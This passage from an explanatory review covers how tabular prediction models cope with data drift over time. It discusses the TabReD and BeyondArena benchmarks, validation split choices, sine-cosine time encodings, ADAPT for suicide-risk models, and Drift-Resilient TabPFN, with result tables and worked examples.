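Rubachev and colleagues at the Russian technology company Yandex and HSE University built a benchmark of eight dated datasets with time-based splits. Four come from Kaggle competitions and cover Moscow house prices, home insurance sales, shoppers' use of discount offers, and the Home Credit loans. The other four come from live systems that predict restaurant cooking times, grocery delivery times, driving times and temperatures. The datasets have between 98 and 1,026 features each, while most older benchmark datasets have fewer than 60.

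The table shows average ranks across all eight datasets (1 is best) and scores on three of them. MLP-PLR is a neural network that first converts each numeric input into a set of sine and cosine values.

| Model | Average rank | Loan defaults (AUROC) | Discount offers (AUROC) | Temperature (root mean squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several MLP-PLR networks, averaged | 2.4 | 0.859 | 0.598 | 1.495 |
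| XGBoost | 2.9 | 0.867 | 0.576 | 1.467 |
| LightGBM | 3.1 | 0.866 | 0.576 | 1.463 |
| CatBoost | 3.4 | 0.862 | 0.560 | 1.469 |
| Plain neural network | 5.0 | 0.855 | 0.602 | 1.547 |
| ModernNCA | 5.6 | 0.853 | 0.577 | 1.506 |
| TabR | 6.0 | 0.850 | 0.594 | 1.467 |
| Linear model | 8.8 | 0.817 | 0.567 | 1.768 |

To see whether the type of split matters, Rubachev and colleagues tested four of the algorithms on three time-based splits and three random splits of the same size. The algorithms ranked differently under the two types of split. XGBoost had a larger lead over the neural networks under random splits than under time-based ones, possibly because it used information from the test period. TabR also looked better under random splits, where it beat the plain network on two datasets and XGBoost on the temperature data.

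TabR and ModernNCA are retrieval models, which look up similar past cases and base their prediction on those cases' outcomes. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that drift makes the old cases less useful. Suppose the three flats most similar to one now for sale sold for about $100,000 five years ago, and prices have since risen by 30%. A model that averages their sale prices will predict about $100,000 instead of about $130,000. The researchers did not test this explanation separately, and they think the many noisy, overlapping features may also make similar cases harder to find.

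The choice of test period can matter more than the choice of algorithm. BeyondArena, the benchmark of 142 datasets from *Beyond IID*, includes the same discount offers and tests each algorithm on several successive periods. The average AUROC ranged from 0.624 for the worst algorithm to 0.652 for the best, a difference of 0.028. The standard deviation of a single algorithm's score across periods was about 0.04.

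### Which records to hold back

Developers also need to hold back some of their older records as a validation set. A neural network passes over its training data many times, and developers stop training when its score on the validation set no longer improves. TabReD validates on the latest block of records before the test period to imitate deployment, so the network never trains on that block. If a company has 25 months of records and holds back the last five, the newest training case is five months old on the day of launch.

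Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, changed only how TabReD divides the records from before the test period. When they picked the validation cases at random, scores on the later test data rose by an average of 2.17% across 11 algorithms. The test cases still came later than all the others, unlike in a random test split.

To explain the gain, the researchers varied one factor at a time with three algorithms. Training on records closer to the test period raised scores by 1.62% on average. The increase was 2.19% for ModernNCA, a retrieval model, which fits the idea that such models perform worse when they draw on old cases. Making the time gap between training and validation closer to the gap between training and testing added a further 0.59%. This gap matters because a model tuned on next week's cases may do poorly on cases from three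 months ahead.

Cai and Ye then designed a time-based split that trains on the newest records and validates on older ones. Older records can stand in for future ones because five months of gradual drift can be about equally large in either direction. Validating on older records lowered scores by 0.91% compared with validating on newer ones, but training on recent data raised them by more. Overall, the split raised scores by 2.18%, about the same as random validation. Its standard deviation between repeated runs was 17% higher than that of TabReD's split, while random validation's was 154% higher, so Cai and Ye don't recommend random validation itself.

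*Beyond IID* appears to contradict them, because it reports better results with blocks of time than with random validation. It uses cross-validation, which for most datasets means dividing the training period into eight blocks, training eight models that each leave out a different block, and averaging their predictions. Every record, including the newest, therefore helps to train seven of the eight models. The random version does the same with eight random groups of records.

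The two studies made different comparisons. Cai and Ye compared random validation with a single late block that never entered the training data, and most of the gain from random validation came from training on those recent records. In BeyondArena, both methods used all the records, so random validation had no such advantage. The BeyondArena result is also not strong evidence for time blocks. *Beyond IID* tested only three simple types of model on one test split per dataset, and it combined the temporal datasets with grouped ones, in which several rows come from the same patient, machine or other source. Random validation puts rows from the same source in both the training and validation sets, which makes the task look too easy, so the grouped datasets may account for much of the difference.

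In both studies, training on the newest records improves the final model. Developers could also choose the settings first and then train one new model on all the data, but they would have no validation data left to show when to stop training. *Beyond IID* calls the best way to combine these steps an open question.

### Telling the model the date

Many developers delete the date of each case before training, because a model can't learn much from dates that will never recur. Cai and Ye found that adding the date to three neural networks as a single number lowered scores slightly (by 0.05%), and splitting it into year, month, day and so on lowered them by 0.39%. They had more success with waves. For a date t and a cycle of length T, the time encoding contains the values

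sin(2πkt/T) and cos(2πkt/T) for k = 1, 2, 3, …

The encoding represents a time t as sin(2πkt/T) and cos(2πkt/T), where the cycle length T is a day, a week, a month or a year. Larger values of k capture finer patterns within each cycle. Times that are close in the cycle get similar values. For example, 23:00 and 01:00 are 22 hours apart as plain numbers, but with T = 24 hours and k = 1 they become (−0.26, 0.97) and (0.26, 0.97). Developers can also add a straight-line trend.

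The time encoding raised scores by an average of 0.54%. The plain network gained 1.31% and ModernNCA 0.30%, but MLP-PLR, which already expands its numerical inputs into waves, gained only 0.01%. Cai and Ye had found that a plain network trained on the home insurance data could distinguish weekdays from weekends but had lost the yearly cycle in its inputs. With the time encoding, it also distinguished individual days of the week. Because waves repeat, they can help a model with recurrent drift, but they can't help it anticipate a structural break.

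In the later *Feature-aware Modulation*, Cai and Ye use the time encoding to correct features whose meaning changes, such as a salary. The model replaces each value x with

γ(t) × YJ(x; λ(t)) + β(t)

YJ is the Yeo-Johnson transformation, which makes a lopsided distribution more symmetric. It leaves x unchanged when λ = 1, as in this example. Suppose salaries average $40,000 in one year with a standard deviation of $10,000. With x in thousands of dollars, γ = 0.1 and β = −4 turn a salary of $50,000 into 0.1 × 50 − 4 = 1, which means one standard deviation above average. If salaries later average $50,000 with a standard deviation of $12,500, γ = 0.08 and β = −4 turn the same salary into 0, which means average. The rest of the model can then use the same rule for high earners in both periods.

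The network learns γ, β and λ as functions of the date. For a future date, it has to extrapolate them from past trends, since it doesn't measure that month's salaries. If wages jumped unexpectedly after training, the correction would be wrong. Developers who know that the meaning of a salary changes over time could instead divide each salary by the current average wage. The learned correction is more useful when a model has hundreds of features and nobody knows which ones have changed their meaning.

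On TabReD, the method raised the plain network's scores by an average of 2.09%, and correcting only the inputs raised them by 1.83%. Cai and Ye also applied it to TabM, an efficient ensemble of neural networks. The corrected TabM had an average rank of 3.5, the best of 20 methods and ahead of CatBoost at 4.4. Cai and Ye believe this is the first time that a neural network has consistently beaten boosted trees under temporal shift.

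The improvements behind that rank were mostly small. TabM's temperature error fell from 1.489 to 1.479, while its AUROC for discount offers fell slightly, from 0.633 to 0.632. Its AUROC for loan defaults rose more, from 0.829 to 0.846, but XGBoost reached 0.864 without the correction. The plain network is also a questionable baseline, because it scored only 0.551 on loan defaults in these tests, compared with 0.855 in the original TabReD tests. It probably failed to train properly, and the correction raised its score only to 0.553.

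### Preparing for shifts that have not happened

Domain generalisation methods look for patterns that stay the same across several past periods, because these may last. Unsupervised domain adaptation also uses recent cases whose outcomes are still unknown, and aims to make the model treat old and new cases alike.

Neither family of methods has done well on tabular data. Rubachev and colleagues tried DeepCORAL, which makes a network's internal summaries of cases from different periods more similar. They also tried refitting only the network's last layer on the latest 20% of the training data. Overall, neither method did better than ordinary training. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, Guo and colleagues trained models with both families of methods on intensive care patients in Boston from 2008 to 2016 and tested them on patients from 2017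 to 2019. These models were no more robust than those from ordinary training on the same years.

One reason may be that matching the inputs of two periods addresses covariate shift but not concept shift, which no method can detect from unlabelled records alone. Looking for stable patterns can also discard useful features, as happened when models used only likely causes of the outcome.

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, take a more cautious approach with a method called ADAPT. They assume that the future will resemble some mixture of the past and the present, and build a model in three steps:

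1. Fit a separate logistic regression to each past year and to the current year, giving one list of feature weights per year.
2. Form weighted averages of these lists, and keep those that still predict well on current patients set aside for the purpose. Each one represents a plausible future.
3. Choose the feature weights whose worst result across all these plausible futures is as good as possible.

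Suppose a diagnosis had a weight of 0.2 in one year and 0.6 in another. The mixtures cover every value from 0.2 to 0.6, and the second step might narrow this range to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without that step, the method would also guard against conditions that disappeared long ago and would make worse predictions for current patients. The third step uses an approximation that takes a single calculation. A hospital needs only the weights from earlier years, so it can use the method even if it can't share or keep the old patient records.

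Xiong and colleagues tested ADAPT on psychiatric patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, with records from 2005 onwards. The models predicted suicide attempts within a year. They measured ageing as the loss from staleness divided by the new model's advantage over guessing:

ageing = (AUROC of new model − AUROC of old model) / (AUROC of new model − 0.5)

Ageing is the AUROC lost by using an old model instead of a new one on the same patients, as a share of the new model's AUROC above 0.5, the level of chance. If the new model scores 0.80 and the old one 0.77, the ageing is 0.03/0.30 = 10%. Models trained with ADAPT aged by an average of 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight, compared with 5.1% and 12.1% for a logistic regression trained on all past years together. Models trained on a single year aged by more than 17% in eight years. ADAPT also had the highest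 average AUROC on current patients, 0.815, compared with 0.800 for the model trained on all years. Its advantage held at Duke University's hospitals, where models trained in Massachusetts averaged 0.800 on 2020 patients with ADAPT and 0.771 with all years combined.

The comparison includes only linear methods, so it doesn't show whether ADAPT beats boosted trees, and it measures only ranking. The researchers had also grouped old and new diagnosis codes into broader clinical categories, which already gave their features some protection against the 2015 coding change. Mixtures can't go beyond what has already happened. If the weight in the example, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, fell to −0.3, no mixture would include it. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that an unprecedented event such as a new pandemic would require other strategies.

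### Models that read the training table

A tabular foundation model works differently from all of these. Its developers train it once, on a huge number of tables. To use it on a new task, an analyst gives it the whole training table, outcomes included, together with the new cases. The model reads the table as context and predicts the missing outcomes in one step, without changing any of its own weights:

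prediction = f(new case, training table)

An ordinary model must be refitted when new records arrive, whereas here the analyst only replaces the table. The pretrained health-record models described earlier still needed a logistic regression for each outcome. But the new records still need outcomes, and a lender would wait just as long for those. Old rows in the table could also make the predictions less accurate, as they can with a retrieval model.

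*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) trains such a model to handle data that drifts. It builds on TabPFN, which learns from artificial tables. A computer draws a random network of causes and effects, generates cases from it, and hides some of the outcomes for the model to predict. In the drift-resilient version, a second random network changes the strength of some causal links over time. Depending on which links change, this produces covariate shift, label shift or concept shift. After training on about 31 million artificial tables, the model has learned to extend trends it finds in a new table.

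The model averaged an AUROC of 0.832 on later periods of 18 datasets, 8 artificial and 10 real, compared with 0.786 for the best alternative, an unmodified TabPFN that also received the dates. About 93% of that gain came from the artificial datasets, where AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.844. On the real datasets, the model scored 0.822 and the best alternative, TabPFN without dates, scored 0.820, a difference well within the margin of error. Real drift is more complicated and harder to extrapolate than artificial drift, which follows the kind of pattern the model saw in training.

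The improvement in calibration carried over better to the real datasets, where calibration error fell from 0.083 to 0.062. In an artificial example, the model became less certain as it predicted further ahead. A model that can't predict how the data will change can still give less extreme probabilities.

In the same tests, discarding older data hurt performance on the real datasets. When Helli and colleagues gave the unmodified TabPFN only the latest period of each dataset, its AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.787, and CatBoost's fell from 0.794 to 0.752. On the artificial datasets, where the drift was stronger, the latest period alone worked better than the full history without dates.

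Tabular foundation models are best suited to small tables, because the computation they need rises steeply with the number of rows. BeyondArena compares three of them with eight other types of model on 103 datasets with random splits, 21 with time-based splits and 18 with grouped splits. The foundation models were competitive or better on tables of up to 100,000 rows but fell behind on larger tables and on grouped data. RealMLP, an ordinary neural network whose settings the researchers tuned for each dataset, had the best average rank on the time-based datasets.

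Foundation models may rank worse on time-based datasets because of the datasets' size rather than change over time, since 57% of these datasets have more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts the rank of the best foundation model among 28 entries. They had added a fourth foundation model for this analysis. Having more than 100,000 rows worsened the rank by 8.0 places, and grouped data worsened it by 5.9. A time-based split worsened it by 3.8 places before adjusting for size, but by only 0.2 places after. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted estimate runs from 2.8 places better to 3.1 places worse, so the analysis found no effect of time but can't rule out a moderate one.

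Several of the researchers have an interest in the outcome. Some helped create TabPFN or TabICLv2, another foundation model in the test, and four are affiliated with Prior Labs, a company that develops such models. One also co-created RealMLP. The weak results on large and grouped tables go against most of these interests. The finding that time is not a special weakness is more favorable to them, and it is based on only 21 datasets.

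### A high rank and a slow decline

Ranks can't show whether a model decays, because the order of the models stays the same if they all lose 0.05 of AUROC on later data. BeyondArena's result on time therefore shows only that foundation models did not clearly decay more than their competitors.

Helli and colleagues also scored their models on held-out cases from the training period, so their results show both the level and the fall. These are the average AUROCs on the ten real datasets:

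| Model | Cases from the training period | Later cases | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.887 | 0.822 | 0.065 |
| TabPFN without dates | 0.882 | 0.820 | 0.062 |
| TabPFN with dates | 0.894 | 0.816 | 0.078 |
| CatBoost with dates | 0.862 | 0.796 | 0.066 |
| XGBoost with dates | 0.845 | 0.793 | 0.052 |

The model designed to resist drift scored highest on later cases, but its AUROC fell by about as much as CatBoost's. XGBoost's AUROC fell least, but it scored lowest on later cases. If the later cases were harder to predict, that also contributed to these falls. On the Home Credit loans, Rubachev and colleagues found that errors became less frequent over time even though the data were drifting, possibly because the later loans were easier to predict. They expect a model trained on loans from the later period would have done better still.

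A model that declines slowly may have been poor from the start. In the suicide-risk study, Xiong and colleagues included an older method called maximin, which guards against every past year without checking which years still resemble the present. After eight years it had aged by 5.2%, compared with 7.7% for ADAPT. But its AUROC on current patients averaged 0.730, compared with 0.815 for ADAPT. At these ageing rates, an eight-year-old maximin model would have an AUROC of roughly 0.72, compared with 0.79 for an ADAPT model of the same age.
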